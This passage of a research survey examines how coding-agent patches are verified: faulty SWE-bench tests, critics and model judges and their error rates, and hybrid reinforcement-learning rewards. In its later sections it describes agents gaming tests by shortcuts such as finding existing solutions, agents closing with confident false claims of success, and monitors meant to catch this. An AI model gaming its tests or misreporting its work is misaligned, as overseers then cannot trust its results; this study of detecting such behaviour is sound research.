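*Functionally Equivalent or Not?* found a similar share among 331 test-passing patches on SWE-bench Verified by comparing them with the official fixes. All the patches came from one agent running the open model GPT-OSS-120B. For each patch, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed inputs likely to expose a difference. Separate instances of Claude then predicted what each version of the program would do. Neither instance could see the other version or its prediction, so it could not simply assume that the two would agree.

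Of the 109 patches that the system flagged, 94 (28.4% of all 331 patches) behaved differently from the official fix when the researchers ran them. Fourteen flags were wrong, for example because other code cancelled out the change, and one was inconclusive. The researchers did not run the same check on the 222 unflagged patches, so the true share may be higher.

In one Django task, the official fix and the agent's patch made a function return the same value, but the fix cleared a whole cache while the patch cleared only the part for the default database. A test that checked only the returned value would have missed the difference.

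A patch can differ from the official fix and still be correct, because the official fix is one of several acceptable answers. The official fix may settle details that the issue left open, such as the wording of an error message, or do more than the issue asked. A patch can also add something useful that the official fix lacks.

In one task from MONAI, a medical imaging library, the issue reported that a conversion function added an unwanted dimension to zero-dimensional arrays. The hidden test also runs the function on the integer 5, where a patch that corrects only arrays behaves differently from the official fix. In the SWE-Gym audit, one model's argument was that integers went beyond the issue. The other model's reply was that the issue had named the underlying cause and illustrated it with an integer, so a proper fix had to cover both. Running the code shows that the outputs differ, but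 not which reading of the issue is right.

Zhang and colleagues' rule for false positives reduces this problem because it counts only changes to behaviour that the official fix left unchanged. The equivalence study has no such rule, so its 28.4% measures difference and isn't directly comparable with the 26.1% from SWE-Gym.

Besides the failing patches, the four maintainers in METR's study reviewed 265 agent patches that had passed the hidden tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the agents' test-passing patches.

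That doesn't mean half of the patches were false positives. The maintainers rejected some for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, but they rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and those patches may still have done what the issue asked. The maintainers also had no automated tests to run, so they could have missed faults or suspected ones that weren't there.

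### What cleaning the tasks did to training

Zhang and colleagues trained their Qwen model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from the comparison, so a faulty test that rejects every attempt mostly wastes computing time. A test that rejects only some correct attempts is worse because it affects what the model learns.

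One pandas task was to add a warning when users pass JSON text directly to a function. The hidden test required the developers' exact sentence, which the issue didn't give. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence received the reward, and four others failed only because of their wording. GRPO therefore reinforced matching the developers' phrasing over solving the problem.

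The team trained the model on four sets of 512 tasks, with three runs for each set:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified, 397 tasks | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without never-solved tasks | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks raised scores on the two benchmarks by 2.4 and 2.7 points more than training on original tasks of similar difficulty. This is moderate evidence, since each set had only three runs. The two sets' scores overlapped on each benchmark, but every audited run gained more than every original run when averaged across both. Only 42 of the audited tasks had repaired descriptions, so most of the benefit probably came from replacing faulty tasks with sound ones.

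Dropping the tasks that the model never solved takes much less work than an audit, but it didn't give the same benefit. About a fifth of the groups that the model could learn from still came from tasks with faulty tests. The Qwen Team has also reported gains from filtering with an agent that rates each task as a whole.

The extra tests in the last row came from the scripts that had exposed false positives. They covered 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false positives in a sample of patches from training. Rewards on those tasks fell by about 13 points, but the model barely adapted. In the two runs measured, it passed the new tests only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than a model trained without them.

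The benchmark scores couldn't show whether the model wrote fewer wrong patches that pass tests, because the benchmarks' own tests also accept such patches. The experiment therefore supports removing tests that reject correct patches, but it doesn't show how much catching more wrong patches would help training.

### A model proposes and execution confirms

In both the SWE-Gym audit and the equivalence study, a model generates a specific claim, such as "this patch gives a different answer on this input" or "this reasonable patch fails this assertion", and the researchers run the code to check it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro applied this method more loosely. Agents could run tests while investigating a suspect task, but a researcher made the final judgement. That process marked 200 tasks as broken, while a separate review by software engineers marked 249.

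Execution was most useful for false positives, where the models often disagreed. Both models called the patch wrong in 656 cases, but in 172 of those no counterexample held up. Execution changed fewer verdicts on false negatives. From reading the tests alone, Claude matched the final verdict on 91% of tasks and GPT on 95%. The procedure produced some of that agreement, because the team normally cleared a task without running anything if neither model flagged it.

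When a critic's score is added to a test count, no later step checks the reason behind the score. For example, a critic might give a wrong patch 0.9 because the agent sounded confident, and that score would go into the total. If a model instead proposes a counterexample that turns out to be wrong, running it exposes the mistake and the patch is not penalized. A counterexample that holds up also shows a developer exactly what the patch does differently.

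The critic has the advantage of scoring every patch, while a search for counterexamples may find none, which is only weak evidence that a patch is correct.

The audits could also compare patches against an official fix, which a developer with a new bug report doesn't have. The developer could use a generated test, but its expected answer is the model's own guess. Running the test shows whether a patch agrees with that guess, and both may be wrong. The developer could instead run two candidate patches on the same input and look for a difference. A person or a judge could then check the differing outputs against the issue, but these audits did not test this as a way to choose a patch.

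## When do critics and judges give the wrong verdict?

Unlike a counterexample, a critic's score can't be checked by running it. Researchers have studied when critics and judges are wrong by varying what the models read and comparing their verdicts with test results and engineers' opinions.

### What a critic learns from the trajectory

Jain and colleagues measured how much their R2E-Gym critic relied on the agent's account of its own work. They trained separate critics on different parts of each attempt and had each choose among 26 attempts per task on SWE-bench Verified.

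| What the critic reads | Accuracy | Best@26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The paper takes the 5.2-point drop in Best@26 between the top and bottom rows as a sign that the critic relies heavily on features such as the agent's thoughts, the reasoning it writes between commands. But the patch-only critic also lost the commands, error messages and test output. The middle row helps separate the effect of losing the thoughts from the effect of losing the rest. Its original label is "Traj. - Thoughts", and the dash is probably a minus sign, since the caption on R2E-Gym's project page refers to removing thoughts.

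On that reading, removing the thoughts lowered the score by only 1.4 points, or seven tasks out of 500, which could be chance. The other 3.8 points came from the rest of the trajectory, much of which a careful human reviewer would also want as evidence.

The accuracy column shows the opposite, since removing the thoughts accounts for 3.1 of the 3.8 points lost there. Perhaps the thoughts reveal that an agent is struggling with a hard task, which would help a critic predict failure but not choose among attempts at that task. Each row seems to come from a single training run, so the estimates in both columns are imprecise.

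Both columns suggest that the agent's thoughts help a critic on average, but those thoughts can still mislead it in particular cases. This may have happened in the failed SymPy attempt described earlier, where the critic focused partly on the agent's confident claims. Attention weights show which text a model drew on, but finding out whether different text would have changed the score requires changing the text and scoring the attempt again.

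### Does a confident closing message sway a judge?

Li ran an experiment of this kind with three general models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and GPT-6 Sol, as judges. They scored one patch from each of 21 agents for each of 100 issues. Each judge scored each patch three times, in random order: alone, with the agent's own closing message, and with a message the same agent had written about a different issue.

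Adding the agent's own message changed how often the judges accepted failed patches by −1.5 points for Gemini, −0.5 for GPT-5 mini and +0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. All three 95% intervals include zero, and the highest upper limit is 3.5 points. The unrelated message had no detectable effect either. A large average effect is therefore unlikely for these judges, but a small one is possible.

This result doesn't contradict R2E-Gym's, because the two experiments differ in model, training and input. Jain and colleagues' critic learned from labelled trajectories. If confident endings were more common among the successes in its training data, it would have learned to reward them. Li's judges had no such training and read a patch and a short message instead of a long record of the agent's reasoning. Neither experiment included the most informative test, which would be to tone down the confident remarks in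 a trajectory and see whether a trained critic lowers its score.

Some evidence suggests that wording affects judges' ratings. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents, which change bookings and orders in a database. Judges rated conversations containing phrases such as "successfully" 0.27 to 0.36 points higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever the actual outcome. Advani didn't randomise the wording, so those conversations may have differed in other ways too.

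Deleting the closing message didn't solve the problem. Advani tried five judges with five prompts, one of which left the message out, and no combination distinguished false claims of success from real successes with an AUC above 0.65. The comparison was deliberately hard, because every failure in it ended in a confident claim. But a simple classifier trained on word frequencies reached 0.83 on new tasks, so the conversations did contain useful clues.

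On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps, the judges received only the agent's calls to those apps, with no closing message. Their best AUC was 0.54, and they tended to treat a longer sequence of actions as a sign of success. Hiding an agent's confident language may therefore just lead a judge to rely on another weak clue.

### What a patch leaves out

A judge that reads only the patch does not see the agent's claims, but it has to notice what the patch leaves out. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 at SWE-bench tasks. The hidden tests rejected 101 of them, and 76 of those failed because of an omission, such as a missing check or branch.

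In one Django task, the issue required the `__isnull` filter to reject any value other than the booleans `True` and `False`. The agent added a guard that raised an error if the value was `not in (True, False)`, and wrote its own test. The guard looks right but lets the integer 1 through, because Python treats `1` as equal to `True`. The hidden test correctly failed the patch. A judge that read the full trajectory couldn't decide whether the patch was correct.

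Judges can miss what a patch leaves out. When Llama-3.1-8B read only the patches, it accepted all nine omissions in a set of Django tasks. GPT-4.1 caught only 27%. Longer inputs didn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B caught 17% of omissions when given the full trajectory, and none of the six judges did best with that input.

The judges did much better when told what was missing from a patch. Guo and colleagues took 15 official fixes and deleted one necessary piece of logic from each. Naming the missing piece raised GPT-4.1's detection rate from 53% to 100% and Llama's from 7% to 100%. Finding the missing piece automatically is harder. On 122 real attempts, the team gave GPT-4.1 an unverified, automatically compiled summary of requirements and possible gaps. GPT-4.1 rejected 69% of the wrong patches but also 62% of the correct ones, so a rejection was only weak evidence that a patch was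 wrong.

Guo and colleagues also gave the judges the results of the hidden tests, which a developer wouldn't have for a new bug. GPT-4.1 then judged all 122 attempts correctly, as expected, since those results determined which attempts counted as correct. But Qwen2.5-72B, whose prompt also contained unchecked warnings, rejected 47% of the correct patches. On a separate set of 61 correct patches, Llama rejected ten, typically claiming that the tests had failed while quoting the line that reported a pass. Guo and colleagues recommend having the system act automatically on a decisive test result instead of asking a small model to interpret it. R2E-Gym's hybrid rule avoids this misreading because it adds the test count to the critic's score.

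### Stronger agents' failures are harder to catch

Li's main experiment measured how a judge's errors vary with the agent. It used public patches from 35 configurations of mini-SWE-agent, a simple coding agent that people have run with many models. Each configuration had attempted the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The three judges read the issue and the patch, and Li checked their verdicts on 8,743 patches against the results of the hidden tests. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, stopped responding partway through, so Li reports its results separately.

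| Judge | Failed patches accepted (median agent) | Range across agents | Passing patches rejected (median agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% |

GPT-6 Sol accepted fewer wrong patches than the other two but rejected more correct ones. All three were far better at recognising passing patches than failing ones.

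The wide ranges partly reflect which issues each agent failed, so Li also compared failed patches for the same issue. The judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. They also accepted more of the stronger agents' correct patches, but the increase was smaller, so they were worse at separating good patches from bad ones when the agents were stronger. The pattern remained after Li removed empty patches, which every judge had rejected.

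A stronger agent's wrong patches may be closer to correct, like the `__isnull` guard, but Li's data can't confirm this because the agents differed in many ways besides ability. Li also expected judges to accept more failed patches on issues that other agents had solved, since those failures might be near misses. Instead, the estimated acceptance rate was 38 to 48 points lower on issues that every other agent solved than on issues that none did. Faulty tests might explain some of this. If a test requires something the issue never mentions, most agents will fail it, and a judge that accepts their patches may be right.

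After seeing these results, Li repeated the comparison with eight configurations of OpenHands. The judges accepted failures from the stronger four 18 to 28 points more often than failures from the weaker four. The pattern therefore isn't specific to mini-SWE-agent, but the follow-up used the same 250 issues and judges, so it doesn't show that the pattern holds on new tasks.

These results make it risky to assume that a verifier tested on one agent will work as well on a better one. They also agree with the rubric study described earlier, in which passing and failing patches scored much closer together when stronger agents wrote them.

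### Why old error rates mislead on a new agent

A team might try to correct for a judge's errors by measuring how often the judge accepts correct and wrong patches from the current agent, then using those rates to estimate how many tasks the next version solves. People also call this calibration, although it corrects a total count and doesn't make individual scores more accurate.

In an invented example with 100 tasks, the judge accepts 90% of correct patches from each agent, but the new agent's wrong patches are more convincing.

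| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 60 | 70 |
| Correct patches accepted | 54 (90%) | 63 (90%) |
| Wrong patches accepted | 24 of 40 (60%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |
| Total accepted | 78 | 84 |

The true improvement is ten tasks, and the judge's totals suggest six. That is an error of four.

To correct the new total, the team uses the old agent's rates. An agent with no correct patches would have 60 accepted, and each correct patch would add 0.3 to that number, the difference between 90% and 60%. The new agent has 84 accepted, so the estimate is:

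estimated correct patches = (84 − 60) / 0.3 = 80

After the correction, the improvement looks like 20 tasks instead of the true ten, so the error has grown from four tasks to ten. At the old rate, the judge would have accepted 18 of the new agent's 30 wrong patches, but it accepted 21. Dividing by 0.3 makes those three extra acceptances count as ten extra correct patches. Before the correction, a second error partly offset this one, because a judge that accepts many wrong patches makes any real improvement look smaller.

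Li tested this on 20 pairs of successive agent versions with three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. Without correction, the judged improvement differed from the test-based improvement by an average of 3.8 points. Correcting with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points and made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The correction also involves a division that amplifies random error in the estimated rates. But when Li simulated judges whose error rates did not depend on the agent, the correction multiplied the average error by only about 1.7, compared with 5.2 in the real data.

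How much the correction increases error depends on the judge. It raised Claude Opus 5.5's error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points on the patches the model scored before it stopped responding.

Uncorrected verdicts can also misstate the effect of an upgrade. One upgrade of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its success rate by 0.4 points when measured by tests, but raised it by 8.0 points when judged by GPT-5 mini and by 9.6 when judged by GPT-6 Sol. Li recommends running tests or getting expert reviews for both versions on a random sample of tasks, and using the judge's other verdicts only to make the estimate more precise. With 80 sampled tasks, those verdicts narrowed the uncertainty by only about 5%.

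A hybrid selector that treats critic scores as probabilities could have the same problem whenever its developers upgrade the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent changes throughout training, so the critic's error rates may change too.

### Was the test right, or the judge?

The error rates so far treat the hidden tests as correct, but tests sometimes reject good patches and accept bad ones. Li therefore used another model, GPT-5.5, to review a sample of patches. Li gave it the issue, the official fix, the developers' tests and the agent's patch, but not the test results or the judges' verdicts.

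| Hidden tests | Judges | Patches reviewed | GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Most accepted | 175 | 41 (23%) |
| Passed | Most rejected | 175 | 86 (49%) |
| Failed | All rejected | 69 | 2 (3%) |
| Passed | All accepted | 70 | 2 (3%) |

If GPT-5.5's assessments are correct, the judges were wrong in about three-quarters of the cases where they accepted a failing patch, and the judges and the tests were each right about half the time where the judges rejected a passing patch. The judges' false-negative rates would then considerably overstate their mistakes, while their false-positive rates would be more accurate. In 18 of the 41 disputed failures, GPT-5.5 reported that the tests were stricter than the issue.

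GPT-5.5 disputed test failures from strong and weak agents at similar rates, which suggests that faulty tests don't explain why judges accept more of the stronger agents' failures. But GPT-5.5 is also a language model and may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared the same 489 patches for two human reviewers, who have not yet labelled any. Until they do, the study can't establish which verdict was correct in any of these disagreements.

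Sometimes the test and the judge check different things. Li also had judges assess customer-service conversations from τ-bench, a benchmark that rewards an agent for leaving the database in the correct state. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat GPT-4o by 9.0 points, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8. The store's policy told agents not to send a message and use a tool in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, and GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in about a third of its rejections of Claude's successes. The judge had reason to object because its prompt asked whether the agent followed the policy, but the benchmark doesn't check that rule. A coding judge that enforces a project's style rules could disagree with the hidden tests in the same way.

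### Judges against people

Engineers at Google checked both a test and a judge in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025). The study collected 115 patches for 48 bugs found by Google's sanitizers, which are tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. Every patch passed the test that reproduced its bug.

For each bug, a model drafted a rubric from the bug report and the official fix, and engineers corrected it. Three of the researchers then used the rubrics to label each patch valid or invalid, and settled disagreements by discussion. They labelled 44 patches valid and 71 invalid, so the reproduction test alone had let through many patches that the engineers wouldn't accept.

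The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, used the same rubrics but didn't see the engineers' labels. It accepted 41 of the 44 valid patches, a recall of 0.93. It also accepted 22 of the 71 invalid ones, so only 41 of the 63 patches it accepted were valid, a precision of 0.65. Its rejections were much more reliable, since the engineers had labeled 49 of the 52 rejected patches invalid.

That record is much better than the one in Li's sample, where GPT-5.5 agreed with only about half of the judges' rejections of passing patches. The settings differ in ways that favour Gemini. SWE-bench's hidden tests include regression checks, so fewer bad patches should pass them than would pass a single reproduction test. Gemini also had a rubric based on the official fix, which Li's judges lacked.

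The judge did much worse without the engineers' corrections to the rubrics. The engineers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements that a correct fix didn't need. With the uncorrected drafts, the judge's recall fell to 0.66 and its precision to 0.60. With the official fix instead of a rubric, its recall was 0.84 and its precision was 0.56. A developer with a new bug report has no official fix, so a rubric written for that bug would probably be even less reliable.

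Many of the judge's errors were on patches that people also found difficult. The three engineers initially disagreed on 34 patches, which included 14 of the judge's 22 false positives. On the 81 patches where the engineers agreed from the start, the judge's precision was 0.80. In an earlier trial with 52 patches, three engineers who each wrote their own rubric had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three new engineers using shared rubrics reached 0.66.

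Shared rubrics make people's labels more consistent, but not necessarily correct. The judge and the engineers followed the same rubric, so a mistake in it could lead both to the same wrong answer. Some rubrics also covered design and coding style, so a patch could fix the bug and still count as invalid. The study therefore measures whether the judge applied Google's standards as the engineers did, which is a stricter test than whether a patch did what the bug report required.

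In a few cases, the test result alone showed that the judge was wrong. When Shi and colleagues ran the judge on a larger set of 504 patches that had passed their tests, it rejected 219. For five of those, its explanation mentioned compilation errors, but the patched code must have compiled for the tests to run. The rubrics had required extra files that those patches didn't need.

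## What happens when the combined score becomes the training reward?

At least three teams have added a critic's or judge's score to the test result during reinforcement learning. In each team's formula, the added score distinguishes between attempts with the same test result, but passing attempts still score higher than failing ones.

### From rewards to updates

GRPO and similar methods compare each attempt's reward with the average for its group of attempts at the same task:

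advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training raises the probability of the text and commands the agent wrote in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose one of four attempts passes its tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25, so before dividing by the standard deviation, the passing attempt has an advantage of +0.75 and each failing one has −0.25. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero.

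Groups in which every attempt gets the same result are common on hard tasks. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1−p)^G, where G is the number of attempts and p is the agent's success rate on the task. With 16 attempts and a success rate of 5%, 44% of groups provide no training signal. As *Selective Rollout* (2026) explains, changing how the baseline is calculated doesn't help, because subtracting any baseline taken from the group leaves zero when all the rewards are equal.

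### SWE-RM's reward

Shum and colleagues add their critic's score to the test result:

reward = 1 + critic score, if the patch passes

reward = critic score, if the patch fails

reward = −0.5 + critic score, if the agent doesn't finish

The critic score lies between 0 and 1, so a passing patch gets a combined score between 1 and 2, and a failing one between 0 and 1. A passing patch can never rank below a failing one, although the two could in principle tie at 1. If a wrong patch passes the tests and a correct one fails, the critic can't reverse their order.

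This reward uses only the fail-to-pass tests, which also supplied the critic's training labels, so the tests and the critic may both fail to penalise a patch that breaks something else.

The critic matters most when every attempt fails. Here is an invented group of four, with advantages before scaling:

| Attempt | Critic score | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | +0.55 |
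| B | 0.2 | 0 | −0.15 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | −0.15 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The tests give no signal, so the whole update depends on the critic. If A is a correct patch that a faulty test rejected, like the 30 Moto attempts described earlier, the hybrid reward reinforces correct work that a test-only reward would not. If A is wrong but convincing, the agent learns to write more patches like it, and the test results do not counteract this.

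Scaling makes the critic's influence in such groups hard to limit, because scores that barely separate the attempts can produce as strong an update as scores that clearly favor one. Suppose the critic had scored the four attempts 0.39, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.31. The gaps between the scores and the standard deviation would both be a tenth as large, so the scaled advantages would still be about +1.72, −0.47, −0.47 and −0.78.

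The critic can also change the direction of an update when the tests do give a signal. Suppose the critic scores stay the same but D passes:

| Attempt | Tests | Hybrid reward | Advantage, tests only | Advantage, hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails | 0.9 | −0.25 | +0.30 |
| B | Fails | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| C | Fails | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| D | Passes | 1.1 | +0.75 | +0.50 |

D still ranks first, but A now has a positive advantage, so training makes A more likely even though it failed. In a group where most attempts pass, a passing attempt with a low critic score can fall below the mean, and training then makes it less likely. Ranking every pass above every failure therefore doesn't stop the critic from affecting which attempts training encourages.

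### Other ways to learn from failed groups

A developer can also deal with all-fail groups without a critic, most simply by making more attempts. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* trained a conversational agent that uses tools, and allotted 16 attempts to each task that had failed four times. Of 112 such tasks, 70 then produced both successes and failures.

*FC-SWE* (2026) describes a method that resets the repository after a coding agent's attempt fails, then starts a new attempt with the failed patch and the verifier's feedback. DAPO, another common method, drops groups with identical rewards and replaces them with other tasks, which keeps the training batch full but wastes the attempts already made.

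More attempts and retries can restore a training signal only if the agent eventually passes the tests. They don't help when the tests reject every reasonable patch, but a good critic might. However, a critic's ranking of failed attempts can't replace a successful one. *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026) identifies exploration as the central problem in groups where every attempt fails, because they contain no successful behaviour to reinforce.

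### SWE-RM's training results

Shum and colleagues tested their reward on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had already fine-tuned on agent trajectories. They took training tasks from SWE-Gym and a similar collection, SWE-rebench, removed those that were too easy or too hard, and had the agent make 16 attempts at each of the rest. Removing the hardest tasks should have left fewer groups in which all 16 attempts failed, but the team doesn't report how many remained, so it isn't clear how much these groups contributed to the results.

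With one attempt per task on SWE-bench Verified, the model trained on the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of tasks and the model trained on tests alone solved 51.8%. Training on tests alone progressed slowly and levelled off early. Training on the critic alone improved faster at first but did less well in the later stages, which the team attributes to errors in the critic's scores. Training on the hybrid reward improved faster and more smoothly than training on tests alone.

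The team also ran the trained models on four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Hybrid | Critic only | Tests only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 22.4% | 20.4% | 20.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 35.7% | 33.0% | 33.3% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 20.0% | 18.8% | 18.5% |
| Terminal-Bench | 32.5% | 31.3% | 30.0% |

The three-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is about one standard error. With 500 tasks and success rates near 53%, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Comparing the two models task by task would probably reduce that uncertainty, but Shum and colleagues don't report such a comparison or any repeated training runs.

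The hybrid also leads by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the other benchmarks, so the gap is less likely to come from chance in the evaluation. This is weaker evidence against a lucky training run, because all five results come from the same trained models.

Training on the critic alone roughly matched training on tests alone on these four benchmarks. This could be useful for tasks that have no tests, although the critic had learned from test results.

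### Why equally good selectors trained agents differently

The two critics mentioned earlier were almost equal as selectors, but one of them made training collapse. Shum and colleagues had trained both on 20,000 examples. The better critic's examples came from several agents and task collections, with two successes for every failure. The examples for the critic that caused the collapse came from one task collection and from a different agent than the one it would score, with four failures for every success. This critic often scored successful attempts low and failed ones high.

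These critics appear to have supplied the whole reward, so the collapse doesn't show what would happen if a developer combined a bad critic with tests. The ordering in the hybrid formula might have prevented the collapse.

Calibration alone doesn't guarantee that a critic gives the right updates on average, although Shum and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated critic does. If 60% of attempts succeed, a critic that scores every attempt 0.6 is perfectly calibrated, but every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing.

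Comparing attempts within a group also cancels some calibration errors. If the critic overrates every attempt at a task by 0.2, the group mean rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change. Subtracting the mean doesn't correct ranking errors, where the critic scores a wrong attempt above a correct one at the same task. Ranking errors therefore seem a more likely cause of the collapse than poor calibration itself, though the experiment can't confirm this.

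### Using the agent as its own judge

In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid training a separate critic. In their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the model being trained also compares pairs of its own attempts. Both attempts in a pair are at the same task and have the same test result, so the model never decides whether an attempt passed.

Before each comparison, the system removes the agent's thoughts and shortens long outputs, leaving mainly its actions and their results. The judge also sees the official fix, which the agent doesn't see while working. If both attempts failed, the judge is told to favor the one that made more useful progress, for example by searching the relevant code, gathering evidence or making sensible edits. The judge picks a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong.

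The system converts these comparisons into a score for each attempt, sets scores near the group's average to zero and rescales the others to lie between −1 and 1. The main version adjusts only the rewards of failed attempts:

reward = 1, if the patch passes

reward = 0.15 × relative score, if the patch fails

A failed attempt can therefore earn at most 0.15. This limit holds even in groups where every attempt fails, because Wu and colleagues subtract the average reward of the other attempts in the group but don't divide by the standard deviation. The largest possible advantage in a group of eight failures is about 0.17, compared with 1 for a single pass among seven failures. The judge can influence what the agent learns from failures, but a success has a much larger effect.

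Wu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on R2E-Gym tasks and ran each trained model three times on SWE-bench Verified:

| Model and training steps | Tests only | With self-judging |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| 14 billion parameters, 400 steps | 32.1% | 34.7% |
| 32 billion parameters, 270 steps | 34.4% | 35.5% |

Scores also rose by 0.9 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench-Live Lite and by 0.8 to 1.5 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Running each model three times reduces chance variation in the scores, but it doesn't show how much they would vary if the team repeated the training. Each training run took six to eight days, which helps explain why the team reports no repeat runs.

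The judge's preferences seem to matter. When the team replaced them with random rewards of the same size, the smaller model scored 30.9%, almost the same as with tests alone. It scored 33.2% when the judge rated only failures, 33.1% when it rated both failures and successes, and 32.0% when it rated only successes. Most of the benefit therefore came from distinguishing between failures. These include failures in groups where other attempts passed, so the result doesn't show how much the judge helps when every attempt fails.

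Self-judging made training take about 20% longer. Training that much longer without self-judging probably wouldn't have given the same gain, since the smaller model did better after 270 steps with it than after 400 steps without it.

The method needs the official fix, which training tasks usually include. Access to the fix should help the judge recognise progress, but it may also bias the judge towards attempts that resemble the developers' solution over equally good but different ones.

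### SWE-TRACE's checklist reward

*SWE-TRACE* also adds a score to the test result, based on the weighted checklist described earlier. The paper's abstract describes the training reward as feedback on intermediate steps, but the formula gives each finished attempt a single score:

reward = γ + (1 − γ) × checklist score, if the patch passes

reward = (1 − γ) × checklist score, if the patch fails

The developer chooses γ, a number between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, passing attempts earn between 0.7 and 1 and failing ones between 0 and 0.3, so the gap between them is always at least 0.4. But this system divides by the standard deviation, so the gap doesn't limit the checklist's influence when all the attempts fail.

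Training with the checklist gave better results than training the same fine-tuned models on tests alone. The success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 61.1% to 63.5% for a 30-billion-parameter model and from 36.2% to 38.9% for a 4-billion-parameter model. Both models also used about 10% fewer tokens per issue. Tests alone don't reward using fewer tokens, but the checklist can include a limit on the number of steps.

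An example from phone-interface agents shows why designers score passes above failures. *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a reward that gave an agent 1 point for each step a judge approved, for up to 30 steps, but only 10 points for completing the task. A long failed attempt could therefore earn more than a short successful one. The developers replaced this with a reward that penalises wrong actions and unsuccessful endings.

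The three coding rewards differ mainly in how much room they leave between passing and failing:

| System | Reward for a pass | Reward for a finished failure | Smallest gap | Gain over tests alone on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-RM | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 3.0 points |
| Behavioral Self-Rewarding | 1 | −0.15 to 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.1 to 2.6 points |
| SWE-TRACE | γ to 1 | 0 to 1 − γ | 2γ − 1 | 2.4 and 2.7 points |

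The gains are small, but adding the extra score helped in all six comparisons. Three teams using different critics and judges found the same thing, which is stronger evidence than any single result. The gains don't show which gap works best, since the teams also used different models, tasks and scoring methods.

### When a passing patch deserves no reward

An agent can sometimes pass the tests by a shortcut, such as finding an existing solution instead of working one out. A reward that always scores passes above failures can't correct this. Suppose one attempt passes by a shortcut and three honest attempts fail, with critic scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Even if the critic detects the shortcut and scores it 0, SWE-RM's formula gives that attempt a reward of 1 and an advantage of +0.6 before scaling, so the agent learns to take the shortcut again.

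*Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) describes a reward that can override the tests. Attempts that pass through a confirmed shortcut receive zero and count as failures. The system then uses a judge to divide the credit among the remaining passes by quality, while keeping the group's total credit the same.

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, June 2026) keeps test results as the basic reward and uses models to handle cases where the tests are misleading. One model filters out unsuitable tasks before training, and a monitor checks the agent's trajectories during training.

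The filter is an agent that explores each task's environment, reads the tests and runs commands to decide whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. The team compared its decisions with human labels using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Given examples and the official fix, the filter scored 0.91 on clarity and 0.81 on whether the tests matched the instructions. Judging the match is harder because the filter has to work out what the tests check.

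Tasks that the agent never solved were much more likely to have unclear instructions or mismatched tests. All-fail groups may therefore include many tasks with unreliable test results. Removing the faulty tasks improved training results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. These results appear as learning curves, without exact figures.

### Monitoring how the agent passed

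The Qwen Team first tried to remove shortcuts from the training environments, for example by cutting off internet access where a task didn't need it. For most of the remaining kinds of shortcut, attempts that used them then passed less often than average. But looking for existing solutions still seemed to help. In the team's review of trajectories, 4.3% of attempts did this, and 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts.

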